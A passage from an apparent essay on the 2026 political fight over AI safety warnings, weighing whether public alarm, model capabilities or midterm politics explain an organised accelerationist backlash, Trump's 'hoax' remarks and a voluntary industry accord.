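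The opposition responded much faster, but that does not mean the second round was more provocative. An opposition that is already organised can respond to any warning in a day, however careful its wording. In 2023, Andreessen had to write his own case against AI safety, and his allies had no organisation devoted to AI. By 2026 they had slogans, a list of the safety movement's donors and a super PAC with tens of millions of dollars. Anton Leicht described this organised opposition months before Coxon resigned. In *Failing the Future*, he wrote that accelerationists were still "repeating yesterday's battles against the 'doomers'", and that they were losing ground because their spending had created defiance instead of the fear they wanted.

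Companies and their allies also had more reason to attack the warnings quickly, because the higher voters rank AI, the harder it is for politicians to ignore their worry about it. According to Johnston, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, found that the salience of AI rose more in a single week that September than in the whole past year. As in the fight over SB 1047, critics attacked the warnings because people were listening to them. However, Johnston does not give the underlying figures, and a jump in one week may not last.

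The most useful evidence on policy is the order of events, which suggests that officials responded more to what the models could do than to what people said about them. The government began to arrange early access to models in the spring, when there was a powerful new model but no public alarm on the scale of September's. When the public was greatly alarmed in September, the government responded with insults and a voluntary accord. The order of events also counts against the claim that the warnings of 2023 had closed officials' minds, since they adopted a form of safety testing about three years later, after Sacks and others had spent much of that time ridiculing the idea.

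The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the warnings, because the models had changed as much as the warnings had. Nobody can tell how the public would have received Coxon's posts in a year without hacking incidents, and officials might have done just as much if the incidents had happened without the posts.

Trump called the warnings a hoax seven weeks before the midterm elections, when anger about data centres was hurting his party, and he accused Democrats of stoking the panic. At the meeting on 29 September, he announced that companies would give more support to schools near data centres or help to reduce energy costs there. The election can explain both the attack and the accord, because he had reason to discredit an issue that helped his opponents and to reassure voters who were worried about it. The lobby groups had raised their money before the new warnings and would have spent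 it that autumn anyway.
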